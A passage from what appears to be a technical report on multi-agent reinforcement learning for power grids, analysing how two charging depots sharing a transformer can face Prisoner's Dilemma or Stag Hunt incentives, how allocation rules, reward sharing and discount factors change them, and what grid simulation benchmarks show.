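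The proof also shows how such a network differs from Gathering. It assumes that no controller's actions change the state of another's devices, and that no controller's policy responds to the state of a neighbour's devices. Gathering breaks the first assumption because its beam removes a rival from play, and the second because agents can see one another. A real network would break the first if one controller could push the voltage far enough for a relay to disconnect its neighbour. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that breaks them loses the guarantee, though its controllers will not necessarily come into conflict.

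A game in which players share scarce equipment can also have a potential. *Charging Games in Networks of Electrical Vehicles* (Beaude, Lasaulce and Hennebel, 2015) models electric vehicles that share one residential transformer. Each vehicle picks a time to start charging and then charges at fixed power without a break. Its cost depends on the total load while it charges, so it has a reason to avoid busy periods. This game has an ordinal potential, meaning that Φ rises whenever a vehicle's own payoff does, though not necessarily by the same amount. The game can have more than one equilibrium, but the loss compared with central scheduling was small and shrank as the number of vehicles grew. Costs in each half-hour depend only on the load in that half-hour, so the model leaves out the gradual heating of the transformer.

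### Two depots on one transformer

The vehicles in that model choose when to charge. If controllers instead choose how much power to claim, and a device cuts them back when they claim too much, the same limited transformer capacity can produce a very different game.

Suppose two vehicle depots with different owners share a transformer rated at 100 kW. Each depot's controller can request 50 or 80 kW, and its reward is the power its depot receives. If the requests add up to more than 100 kW, a limiter cuts both by the same percentage. The overload also wastes a fixed share of what each depot would have received, perhaps because charging has to stop and restart.

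Requesting 50 kW counts as cooperation and requesting 80 kW as defection. If both controllers request 50 kW, each gets 50 kW. If one requests 80 kW and the other 50 kW, the limiter gives the first controller 80/130 of the capacity, or 61.5 kW, and the second 38.5 kW, before the loss. If both request 80 kW, each gets 50 kW before the loss.

| Arrangement | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
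| Pro rata, no loss | 50 | 61.5 | 50 | 38.5 | No dilemma (R = P) |
| Pro rata, 10% loss | 50 | 55.4 | 45 | 34.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Pro rata, 20% loss | 50 | 49.2 | 40 | 30.8 | Stag Hunt |
| Equal awards, 10% loss | 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 | No dilemma |
| Pro rata, 10% loss, reward is the total | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | No dilemma |

At 10% loss, a controller does better by requesting 80 whatever its neighbour does. At 20%, requesting 80 is still better if the neighbour over-requests, but not if the neighbour is restrained, because the controller then gets 49.2 instead of 50. Above a loss of 18.75%, a controller no longer gains by exploiting a restrained neighbour (greed), so its only reason to over-request is that the neighbour might do so (fear).

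Fear may be enough to make controllers over-request. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that independent learners with some randomness in their choices tend toward the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another equilibrium yields more. In a game like this, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a neighbour that chooses either action with equal probability. At 20% loss, requesting 50 against such a neighbour yields 40.4 kW on average and requesting 80 yields 44.6 kW, so noisy learners would probably end up over-requesting. Restraint would become risk-dominant only if the loss exceeded about 32%.

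With no loss, the depots are only dividing a fixed 100 kW, so there is no dilemma. Yet each controller still gains 11.5 kW by over-requesting against a restrained neighbour. A controller can therefore have a motive to displace a rival even when the situation fails the test for a social dilemma. The condition R > P only determines whether the rivalry leaves both sides worse off.

With these two possible requests, the dilemma exists only at intermediate levels of scarcity. If the transformer could carry 120 kW, with the same 10% loss, two controllers that both requested 80 would get 54 kW each, more than the 50 they would get by holding back, so restraint would waste capacity. At 90 kW, even two requests for 50 would overload the transformer, and each depot would get 40.5 kW whether both held back or both over-requested.

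### The rule for cutting back

The table shows the 10% loss under three arrangements with the same transformer, only one of which is a dilemma. One of the other two changes how the limiter divides the power. Economists study this kind of division as the bankruptcy problem, in which claims exceed the amount available. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, compare the pro rata rule with several alternatives, including constrained equal awards, which gives each claimant the smaller of their claim and a common ceiling. With claims of 80 and 50 on 100 kW, the ceiling is 50, so the larger request gains nothing and only triggers the loss.

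Equal awards work this well only because each depot happens to request an equal share when it holds back. A depot that needed just 30 kW could still claim 50 kW and get it. Zumer and colleagues point out that under every standard rule, a larger claim never reduces the award and may increase it.

*Efficient Defection* (Lengyel, 2025) proposes a rule based on entitlements. Anyone who claims no more than their entitlement receives the full claim, and the system cuts back only the excess. The pro rata rule lacks this protection, so the restrained depot in the example falls from 50 to 34.6 kW. In the paper's model, a larger claim carries no penalty, and claiming the maximum is never worse than claiming less. The entitlement rule therefore doesn't prevent over-claiming, but it makes it harmless, because if everyone claims the maximum, each receives their entitlement. On the transformer, this would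 work only if the limiter settled the claims before any power flowed, so that a large request did not cause an overload.

Operators can also check claims. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) cites a 1997 result by Lee and colleagues that proportional allocation can lead buyers to overstate their demand. It sets this problem aside for disaster relief, where authorities can verify demand and punish false reports. A network company could similarly compare a depot's request with the vehicles plugged in there. For vehicle charging, *Distributed control and game design* (2019) instead treats the transformer's limit as a constraint on the owners' combined schedules, so schedules that would overload it are not allowed.

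Scarcity alone therefore does not determine which game the depots play. Even with the same transformer and demand, an engineer may create or remove a dilemma by changing the limiter's formula or the time it takes to restart charging.

### How much reward has to be shared

The table's last arrangement rewards both controllers with the total, which removes both greed and fear. Full sharing is often more than is needed. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much of its own reward each party can keep while still resolving the dilemma. They use the reward exchange that later appeared in SocialJax, where s is again the share each party keeps.

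They call a dilemma resolved when the action that is best for the group is also best for each party, whatever the others do. The game's self-interest level is the largest s that resolves the dilemma. It is 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given by Leibo and colleagues, and 2/3 for both Chicken and Stag Hunt. A high level means that a little concern for the other party is enough to resolve the dilemma. With n parties, the lowest possible level is 1/n, where each party in effect works for the common total.

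For the depots at 10% loss, greed disappears once each controller keeps less than 74% of its own reward, but fear persists at lower values of s. Against a neighbour that requests 80 kW, a controller still prefers to request 80 kW itself until s falls to 50%, where it becomes indifferent. This is because the loss is fixed, so once one depot has overloaded the transformer, a second large request doesn't reduce the total any further. Two controllers that both earn the total could therefore stay at 80 kW each, because neither would increase the total by holding back alone.

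Suppose instead that the loss grows with the overload, from 10% at 130 kW of requests to 20% at 160 kW. P drops to 40 and the other payoffs stay the same, so this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Restraint now always raises the total, and the self-interest level is about 0.74, so each controller could keep nearly three quarters of its own reward and still prefer to request 50 kW.

The self-interest level measures how hard a dilemma is to remove. Economists measure the damage a dilemma does with the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible outcome to the outcome of selfish behaviour. With a fixed loss, mutual over-requesting delivers a total of 90 kW at 10% loss, a ratio of 1.11, and 80 kW at 20% loss, a ratio of 1.25. The 20% case, the Stag Hunt, does more damage even though trust alone would keep both controllers at 50 kW.

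Players can also share rewards only with those whose choices affect them. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player's cooperation benefits both of the others, each can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward. If it benefits only the next player in a ring, each can keep 3/4, provided that it gives the remaining quarter to the one player whose choice affects it. On a network where each controller affects only one neighbour, sharing rewards with the whole fleet would be wasteful.

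For gridworlds, researchers have to estimate the level by experiment. In their 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues trained agents selfishly, then reduced s in steps until the group's return stopped improving significantly. With seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in a version of the harvest game and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent gives each other agent's reward about two fifths the weight of its own.

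Group size also mattered. During selfish training in the harvest game, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven depleted them. Willis and colleagues explain that in a larger group, each agent still keeps the whole gain from an extra apple, but the loss from slower regrowth is spread over more agents. So even if two controllers share a resource well in a test, seven may not.

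### Incentives outside the reward function

A designer's stated reward may not be the real incentive. An engineer may write a reward for the transformer's total throughput, while the company earns money only from its own vehicles. If a manager tests two candidate controllers next to a restrained neighbour, at 10% loss the restrained candidate gets 50 kW and the one that requests 80 kW gets 55.4 kW. A manager who keeps whichever charges more vehicles would choose the second, although nothing in its code gives it a reason to compete.

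This is a good reason to run the test twice, once with the controller's reward and once with the owner's income. The reward still matters because a frozen policy cannot respond to profits that never entered its training. Commercial pressure can act only when people choose, retrain or replace the policy. If they update it periodically, that pressure acts again at each update.

The two tests often give the same result. Within a single company, the owner's income also depends on the total. In market bidding, profit is usually the stated objective, and one generator can gain a sale that another loses. The objection matters most for supervisory controllers that have different owners but share a limit, as at the depots.

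Commercial terms can also encourage restraint. Zumer and colleagues find that, under the pro rata rule, only a penalty of at least the full value of each falsely claimed unit guarantees honest claims in every case. A smaller penalty would be enough for the depots. At 10% loss, charging 35% of the value of a delivered kilowatt for every kilowatt requested above 50 would make 50 the better request whatever the neighbour did. Such a charge would normally be in the owner's contract with the network company, so an auditor who read only the controller's code would miss it.

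## Theory: discounting and long horizons

Prediction 3, that a longer horizon raises aggression, depends on an attack lowering the agent's reward now and raising it later. Retaliation also comes later. A higher discount factor gives more weight to both the later gain and the retaliation, so it can make an agent more aggressive or more restrained. The outcome depends on whether the victim can retaliate and on how long each delay is compared with the agent's horizon.

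### When an attack pays

Suppose that an agent collects 0.5 apples per step while a rival is present. To attack, it gives up 10 steps of collecting while it chases and aims. The rival then leaves the game for 25 steps, during which the agent collects an extra 0.5 apples per step. With discounting, the two sides of the bargain are

cost = 0.5 × (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

gain = 0.5 × γ¹⁰ × (1 − γ²⁵) / (1 − γ)

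The gain has an extra factor of γ¹⁰ because the additional apples only start to arrive after 10 steps.

| Discount factor | Cost | Gain | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 | no |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 4.3 | barely |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 10.0 | yes |

The break-even discount factor is about 0.945, which corresponds to a horizon of 18 steps. It depends on how long the rival is removed, which links prediction 3 to prediction 2. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attack is worthwhile if it removes the rival for at least 12 steps. At 0.95, the minimum is 22 steps. Below about 0.933, even permanent removal is not worthwhile. A removal of 10 steps or fewer is not worthwhile at any discount factor, because the agent gains no more time than it used for the attack.

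These sums assume that the attack always succeeds. If a failed attempt also takes 10 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 needs to succeed about 48% of the time for attacking to be worthwhile. They also assume that the rival never retaliates and that the agent collects more when alone, which is not true when apples are very plentiful.

### When retaliation deters

The simplest retaliating policy is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other party defects and then defects forever. Against such a partner, permanent cooperation earns R/(1 − γ). Defection earns T once and P at every later step, for a total of T + γP/(1 − γ). As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows, cooperation is at least as good when

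γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For the two depots that share a transformer, with the fixed 10% loss, the threshold discount factor is 5.4/10.4, or about 0.52. A controller with a higher discount factor does better by continuing to request 50 kW, if its neighbour would respond to an over-request at the next step.

Other policies retaliate less severely. Tit-for-tat copies the other party's last action. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both parties did the same thing in the previous step and defects if they differed. A single defection therefore leads to one step of mutual defection and then a return to mutual cooperation. The table gives the discount factor that each policy needs at the depots, first with the fixed loss and then with the loss that grows from 10% to 20% when both over-request.

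| Policy | Condition on γ | Fixed 10% loss | Growing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Tit-for-tat | the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (T − R)/(R − P) | impossible | 0.54 |

Win-stay, lose-shift fails under the fixed loss at any discount factor. A controller gains 5.4 kW by over-requesting once and loses only 5 kW in the single step of punishment. If it over-requested at every step, it would alternate between 55.4 and 45 kW, averaging 50.2 kW, slightly more than the 50 kW it gets by not over-requesting.

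That failure matters because learners tend to settle on the forgiving policy. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derived the conditions under which Q-learners keep cooperating and checked them in simulations. In a repeated donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, pairs that began by always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger became unstable when the discount factor was high and exploration was low. Tit-for-tat was not a stable outcome, because a patient learner facing it does best by always cooperating.

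Meeting a threshold does not guarantee that controllers cooperate, because at the fixed 10% loss, mutual over-requesting is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. By the folk theorem, a repeated game usually has a vast number of equilibria when agents are patient and can remember past actions. The learning process determines which one the agents reach.

### What a policy needs in order to retaliate

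To sustain cooperation, a policy must have some record of what happened earlier. One bit of memory is enough for grim trigger. A policy with no access to the past can only repeat an equilibrium of the single-step game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting.

The policy must also be able to detect that a rival defected and identify which one. With two depots, a controller that requests 50 kW and receives less can infer that its neighbour requested too much. With three, it can infer only that a neighbour did, not which one, and retaliating would also hurt the innocent one. If the operator lowered the transformer's limit on a hot day, the controller could receive less even though no depot had defected. When signals are this unclear, any rule strict enough to deter defection will sometimes punish a cooperator.

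Reputation can replace direct experience only if agents can see it. Geng and colleagues modeled agents that each carried a good or bad label based on their last action, which partners saw with probability q. If the label was hidden, partners treated the agent as good. Cooperation with good partners was stable if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor and c and b are the cost and benefit of cooperation. When the benefit is five times the cost, q = 0.25 requires a discount factor above 0.8, and at q = 0.2 or less no discount factor is high enough.

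The state of the shared resource can also serve as a record of past behavior. In another of their models, any defection moves the game into a degraded state where cooperation yields less, and mutual cooperation restores the original state. Agents see the state but not one another's actions, and cooperation is stable if γ exceeds c divided by the difference in benefit between the two states. A limiter that lowered the transformer's rating after an overload, and restored it once both depots held back, would work in a similar way without identifying either depot.

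This kind of feedback weakens as groups grow, because each member has less influence on the state. In a group version with the values used in the simulations, cooperation can be stable among up to three members at a discount factor of 0.7 and up to four at 0.999, but no discount factor sustains it among five.

Finally, an agent must be willing to carry out the punishment. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model parties that can veto one another's proposals and that punish earlier misconduct by vetoing demanding ones. That threat is credible only when the chance of another round is between 2/9 and 0.343. Above that range, a party gains more by letting the proposal pass, because this may restore good relations. Patience can therefore weaken a threat as well as strengthen it. The depots avoid this problem under grim trigger, since over-requesting is already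 the best reply to a neighbour that over-requests.

### A discount factor needs a time step

The rule of thumb for the horizon comes from adding up a constant reward. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the discounted rewards form a geometric series that sums to the reward times 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted steps. Rewards after the first 100 steps still carry 37% of the total weight.

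Those 100 steps cover more than eight hours if each lasts five minutes, but only 100 seconds if each lasts one second. An engineer who shortened the step from five minutes to one second would have to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.99997 to keep the same horizon. Otherwise, an attack that took 50 minutes to prepare would go from worthwhile to worthless, because its reward would begin 3,000 steps away.

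Retaliation is just as sensitive to timing. If the neighbour needs k steps to detect an over-request and respond, the condition for grim trigger becomes γᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With a discount factor of 0.99, the fixed-loss depots meet this condition for delays of up to 65 steps, which is about five and a half hours with five-minute steps but only 65 seconds with one-second steps. A neighbour that relied on the next day's meter readings would respond too late to deter a controller with either step length.

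Engineers usually choose a discount factor because it works well for the task, and that choice may put the controller on either side of these thresholds. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared horizons for a single agent in several gridworlds. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best when the agent foraged for 40 items, and 128 steps worked best in a game with four rooms. The 18-step break-even in the attack example lies between the two foraging values, so tuning for foraging alone could produce an agent with or without a reason to attack.

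### Fixed endings, long-run averages and moving windows

An episodic task has a last step, unlike a continuing task. If both parties know which step is the last, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. The threat of retaliation then cannot deter defection on the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. This argument, called backward induction, applies to the depots at 10% loss, where the single-step game has only one equilibrium. It fails at 20% loss, where mutual restraint is an equilibrium even for a single step.

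In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared how people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that ended at random with how they played games of fixed length, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Uncertainty about the ending can also help. In the *Three steps ahead* model, players differ in how early they learn when the game will end, and efficient play in the early stages can be stable.

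Language models vary in whether they take into account that a game may end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament in which each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Google's Gemini quickly switched to defecting. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and mentioned the horizon in only about 30% of its explanations.

A Gathering agent cannot see how many steps remain, so it cannot wait until the end of an episode to defect. A bidding controller trained on separate 24-hour days might learn to do so if its observations included the hour. It could learn that its actions in the final interval have no later consequences, although the real market opens again the next day.

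For equipment that runs indefinitely, engineers can instead maximise the average reward per step. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) describes this as the limit of suitably scaled discounted reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The choice between the two can affect results even when γ is high. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) tested policies trained with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99 in games with several agents and uncertain dynamics. All had a lower worst-case average reward than a policy trained to maximise it.

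An average-reward controller gives no weight to a one-off gain, so even slow retaliation can deter it if the punishment lasts. But repeated attacks can still raise its average. In the apple example, an agent that repeatedly spends 10 steps attacking and then 25 steps collecting one apple per step averages 0.71 apples per step, compared with 0.5 if it stays peaceful.

Other controllers, including at least one working cooling controller, use a receding horizon. They plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first action, and then plan again. If such a planner weights every step in its window equally and ignores anything later, the attack benefits it only when the window is longer than 20 steps. Grim trigger at the fixed-loss depots deters over-requesting once the window is at least three steps long. A planner with a window of 3 to 20 steps could therefore be deterred by a retaliating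 neighbour but gain nothing from attacking a rival. The deterrence works only if the planner's model includes the neighbour's reaction. If the model treats the neighbour's demand as a fixed forecast, it won't predict the retaliation, however long the window is.

A short moving window does not have the same effect as a known last step, because the end of the window never arrives. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) found that correctly forecasting only a limited number of steps ahead can sometimes lead players to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

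### Why recent studies find more cooperation

Several 2026 studies report the opposite of prediction 3. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or below for every neighbourhood size tested. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes an experiment in which higher discount factors enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated. In *Emergence of cooperation*, cooperation rose only when learning was also slow. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the rise was clearest among models built for reasoning.

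Longer horizons can favour cooperation even when agents cannot retaliate directly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that higher values generally favoured cooperation. Each agent observed only its own last action, so it could not respond directly to a neighbour's defection. Its reward included its reputation, which built up as it cooperated. An infrastructure controller would need a similar term in its reward, or in its owner's contract, to gain the same benefit from a longer horizon.

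In all of these games, no player can remove a rival, so the victim of a defection can still respond at the next step. Economists have studied the contrasting case. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that valuing the future more can make conflict more wasteful. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, modelled two sides that must spend resources to defend their claims in every round unless one eliminates the other.

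In an invented example of their model, two equal sides share a prize of 100 per round, and each spends 10 per round on defence. A fight destroys 20 of the current prize, after which the winner takes every later prize and no longer needs a defence. Fighting lowers each side's expected payoff by 10 in the current round and raises it by 10 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, fighting is the better choice when γ/(1 − γ) > 1, which is true for any γ above 0.5. Retaliation cannot prevent this, because the loser is no longer there to retaliate. When McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on people in a laboratory, a higher chance of further rounds led to more conflict.

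Gathering lies between these cases because a removed rival comes back. Suppose the returning rival in the apple example starts a permanent feud 35 steps after the attack began. At a discount factor of 0.99, the attack is worth 5.3 apples before counting the feud. Attacking leaves the attacker worse off if the feud cuts its income from 0.5 apples per step to less than about 0.425. At a discount factor of 0.95, income would have to fall below about 0.405, so a smaller loss deters the more patient agent.

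The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained could do little to deter each other this way. Each chose its action from the current image, with no memory of earlier attacks. Their policies could reflect the delayed benefit of removing a rival, but they could not retaliate later for a past attack. This is probably one reason longer horizons made them more aggressive, but the 2017 experiments did not test this explanation with agents that had memory.

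Prediction 3 therefore applies best to controllers that can disable a rival for longer than the attack takes, and whose rivals have no record of the attack or cannot identify the attacker. The depots do not meet the first condition, because an over-request reduces the neighbour's power but its controller can still respond. If both controllers keep a record of past cuts, a longer horizon should make restraint easier to sustain.

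## Simulations of power grids and other networks

Theory can identify when two controllers have conflicting incentives, but it doesn't show how learning controllers behave on a network with realistic physics. Researchers study this in simulators that recalculate the flow of power after every action, so one agent's decision can change the current in lines that another agent manages. Most of these simulators give every agent the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. The results therefore show how hard coordination is when agents share a goal, but not whether conflict would emerge if their rewards differed.

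### A transmission grid divided among agents

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which several agents run a high-voltage grid together. The researchers worked with grid operators to build it on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French operator RTE. The benchmark's grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations.

The benchmark divides each grid into zones whose substations are strongly linked to one another and weakly linked to the rest, much as operators draw control areas. The smallest grid has three agents and the largest has 11. An agent can receive either the state of the whole grid or only data from its own substations and some data on the lines to its neighbours. On the smallest grid, the full state contains 473 numbers and a local view contains 49 to 83.

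Agents face two kinds of task. In topology tasks, they reroute power by switching lines on or off or by moving equipment between a substation's two busbars (common connection points). This costs almost nothing, but the number of options grows quickly. A substation with n connected elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible busbar arrangements, or 63 for seven elements and more than 65,000 for the largest substations. In redispatch tasks, local agents cut renewable output and run batteries, while one grid-wide agent adjusts the other generators.

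Agents act every five minutes. An episode lasts 28 days on the smallest grid and seven on the largest, but it ends early for all agents if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. The survival score is the share of the episode completed.

All agents receive the same reward. In topology tasks, it is the sum of three terms, which reward survival, penalise overloaded or disconnected lines, and penalise operating costs. In redispatch tasks, it is one minus the average loading of the connected lines. Some versions add a constraint. One such constraint forbids unmet demand and isolated areas, and another caps the total number of overloads and the disconnections they cause. The agents also share responsibility for violations, because a local decision can affect the entire grid.

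Marchesini and colleagues tested MAPPO, QPLEX and MASAC, three algorithms that train agents together but let them act separately. They compared these with a single PPO agent that sees and controls the whole grid. For the constrained tasks, they used versions of MAPPO and PPO with penalties that grow when the policy breaks a limit. The table gives average survival on two years of test data.

| Controller | Topology, 14 substations | Redispatch, 118 substations |
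|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Fixed rule that reconnects lines | not reported | 0.34 |
| QPLEX | 0.04 | not reported |
| MASAC | not reported | 0.25 |
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| PPO, single agent | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| MAPPO, no unmet demand or isolated areas | 0.19 | not reported |
| MAPPO, capped overloads | 0.04 | not reported |

Three MAPPO agents kept the small grid running for about 22 of 28 days, compared with five days when no action was taken. QPLEX did worse than taking no action. When Marchesini and colleagues gave MAPPO the topology task on the largest grid, survival was close to zero.

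They offer four explanations for that collapse. Useful sequences of actions are extremely rare among the many possible ones. An action that frees capacity in one zone often overloads distant lines. Penalties arrive late and apply to everyone, so it is hard for an agent to connect them to its own actions. Early mistakes can put the grid in a state from which it cannot recover. None of these involves one agent gaining while another loses, which is impossible because they all receive the same reward.

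Dividing control among agents was not the main problem either. On the small grid, the single agent did worse than the three MAPPO agents, even though it observed the whole grid. On the redispatch task, the single agent was behind MAPPO at 3 million training steps and overtook it only after about 10 million.

### The same simulator with one controller

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, provides a fuller comparison using Grid2Op with only one agent. On the 14-substation topology task, PPO kept the grid running for 0.74 of the episode, and for 0.99 with an idle rule that left the grid alone while every line was below 95% of its capacity. These scores are not directly comparable with those for several agents, because this PPO agent chose from 50 actions that the researchers had preselected for keeping the grid running. On two versions of the 118-substation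 grid, the best topology score was only 0.28, even with similar help.

The idle rule had the opposite effect in the multi-agent benchmark, where survival on the small grid fell to about 0.2. The suggested reason is that agents had fewer chances to practise coordinated moves. At each step the three agents choose from 61, 55 and 89 actions, or almost 300,000 combinations. The single agent's shorter list of actions may explain part of the difference, but an operator still could not assume that a rule that helps one controller will also help a group.

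Learned controllers also break limits when they have no rival. In a task from *PowerZooJax*, one agent scheduled 54 generators and was rewarded for keeping operating costs low. It ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, compared with £2.89 million for a rule that used the cheapest generators first. But it overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations and left too little reserve in 7%. Adding penalties for violations cut these figures to 6% and zero, but raised operating costs to £3.50 million a day. An overloaded line on a shared network is therefore not by itself evidence of aggression.

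Another way to reduce clashes is to let several agents make proposals but carry out only one. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Barbieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each region has an agent and a coordinator chooses among the agents' suggestions. Some versions learned faster and performed better than the methods they were compared with. A coordinator with fixed rules was effective on a network with five buses (connection points), but did worse than a coordinator that learned on a larger network. The arrangement suits a single operator, but separate owners would first have to agree on who coordinates.

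### Voltage control with separately owned inverters

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied voltage control on local grids with many solar panels. Each solar inverter was an agent. Every three minutes, it received the measurements from its region and chose how much reactive power to supply or absorb. The researchers tested networks with 6, 22 and 38 agents, using Portuguese demand data and Belgian solar data.

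All agents received the same reward, which fell as voltages moved away from their target and as the inverters used more reactive power. Performance depended heavily on the shape of the voltage penalty. Of the three shapes tested, a different one worked best on each network. The algorithm also mattered, since MAPPO, the strongest multi-agent method on the transmission grid, did poorly here. A coordination failure with one algorithm and one reward is therefore weak evidence of how another design would perform.

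Wang and colleagues compared one of the better algorithms with droop control, a fixed rule by which each inverter responds to its own voltage. On the smallest network, both kept the test voltage within limits in summer and winter, and the learned policy wasted less power. On the largest network in winter, the learned policy adjusted reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both losses and voltage deviations and benefited no one. This probably happened because the agents used the same policy in every season.

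In the model, the inverters belong to independent owners, such as households and companies, but all share a common reward. Sharing a reward may do little harm here, because an inverter can use only the capacity left over after it has delivered its solar power, so its owner loses no energy sales by supporting the voltage. If the network required some inverters to cut their solar output, their owners would lose income while their neighbours benefited, and a common reward would hide that conflict.

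### Households that pay their own bills

Simulations of local energy markets more often reward agents individually. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) modelled consumers whose agents decide when to run appliances. The price of electricity rises with total demand, and each agent minimises its own bill plus the inconvenience of rescheduling appliances.

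In their simplest example, two households prefer to use electricity during the same ten-hour period. If both do, each pays $500. If one switches to another period, each pays $250, and the one that switches also bears $300 of inconvenience. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that switches is $50 worse off, so neither wants to do it.

Taking turns would solve this. The table uses their figures to show a household's average daily cost if each household follows a fixed policy. Households that take turns move on alternate days.

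| This household's policy | Other takes turns | Other never moves |
|---|---|---|
| Takes turns | $400 | $525 |
| Never moves | $375 | $500 |

Each household pays less if it never moves its power use, whatever the other does, yet both would pay less by taking turns. If lower costs count as higher payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like most of the dilemmas in Gathering. But the households harm each other through congestion, because neither can stop the other from using power.

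When Perera and colleagues trained selfish agents on the fuller problem, the highest cost for a group of six over 130 test days was more than double the highest under central planning. Some of that gap may come from imperfect learning rather than conflicting interests, because the selfish learners were compared with a perfect planner. The model also has no wires, so it cannot show overloaded lines or voltage problems.

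They then added a bonus for agents that accepted a cost that lowered prices for others, provided that their own costs and the group's both fell. In the learning experiments, agents with the bonus began to take turns and total cost dropped. In a simplified mathematical model with moderate inconvenience, the saving was about 25%. If only one side had the bonus, the other saved more at low discount factors, although both paid less than with no bonus. Even without the bonus, a higher discount factor favoured taking turns. This is the opposite of prediction 3 but fits the earlier analysis of games in which nobody can remove a rival.

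Selfish agents can also miss opportunities that would benefit them. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five kinds of electricity market in which each participant's reward is its own profit. One is a neighbourhood market where homes with solar panels and batteries trade every 15 minutes without seeing one another's bids. Across the benchmark, agents could fail to discover better strategies, as in the mushroom game, when many of them had to change together or when profits had to fall before they could rise. Some strategies also stopped being profitable because of crowding, as more agents adopted them.

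A mixed reward is another option. In *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera simulated a local market on a 34-node network. Their companion paper on the simulator, *MARLEM* (2026), describes a reward that multiplies an agent's basic reward by a measure of how well the whole market is doing. The best fully decentralised version achieved 91.7% of the coordination score of a centralised benchmark and kept the grid's balance steadier than partly centralised versions did. However, the nine configurations differed in algorithm and training arrangement but not in reward, so we can't tell from the score how much the mixed reward helped.

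Shared storage more closely resembles the harvest game, in which agents could exhaust their own supply. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents, each instructed to protect its own supply, draw on a community energy reserve. They cannot see one another's private data or how much the reserve can sustainably provide. The paper's title describes the outcome as "self-defeating over-appropriation" caused by a coordination failure. The agents choose how much to store, contribute and draw, so they can deplete the reserve but not disable a rival.

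### Effects that spread between controllers

Road traffic gives a clearer case of one controller's results improving while another's get worse. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes a traffic signal that clears its own queue by releasing too many vehicles towards the next junction, which improves its local measure but spreads congestion. A junction may also need to hold a longer queue for a while so that the rest of the road can recover.

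This is an argument about design, not an experimental result, but it shows how an ordinary action can shift a problem onto a neighbour without any equivalent of Gathering's beam. It also shows why individual measures can mislead a learner. A persistent queue at a signal could result from the signal's own timing, vehicles arriving from upstream or a blockage ahead, and the signal's own measures do not easily distinguish these causes. The same problem could arise between power, water and transport systems that depend on one another, where each operator may see even less of what the others are doing.

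### Shared and individual rewards on the same network

A direct test would train the same agents on the same network twice, once with a shared reward and once with individual rewards. None of the studies above does this. The study by Perera and colleagues comes closest because it includes both selfish agents and agents that receive a bonus for helping others. The cooperative and competitive tasks in *PowerZooJax* use different networks and different actions, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reward.

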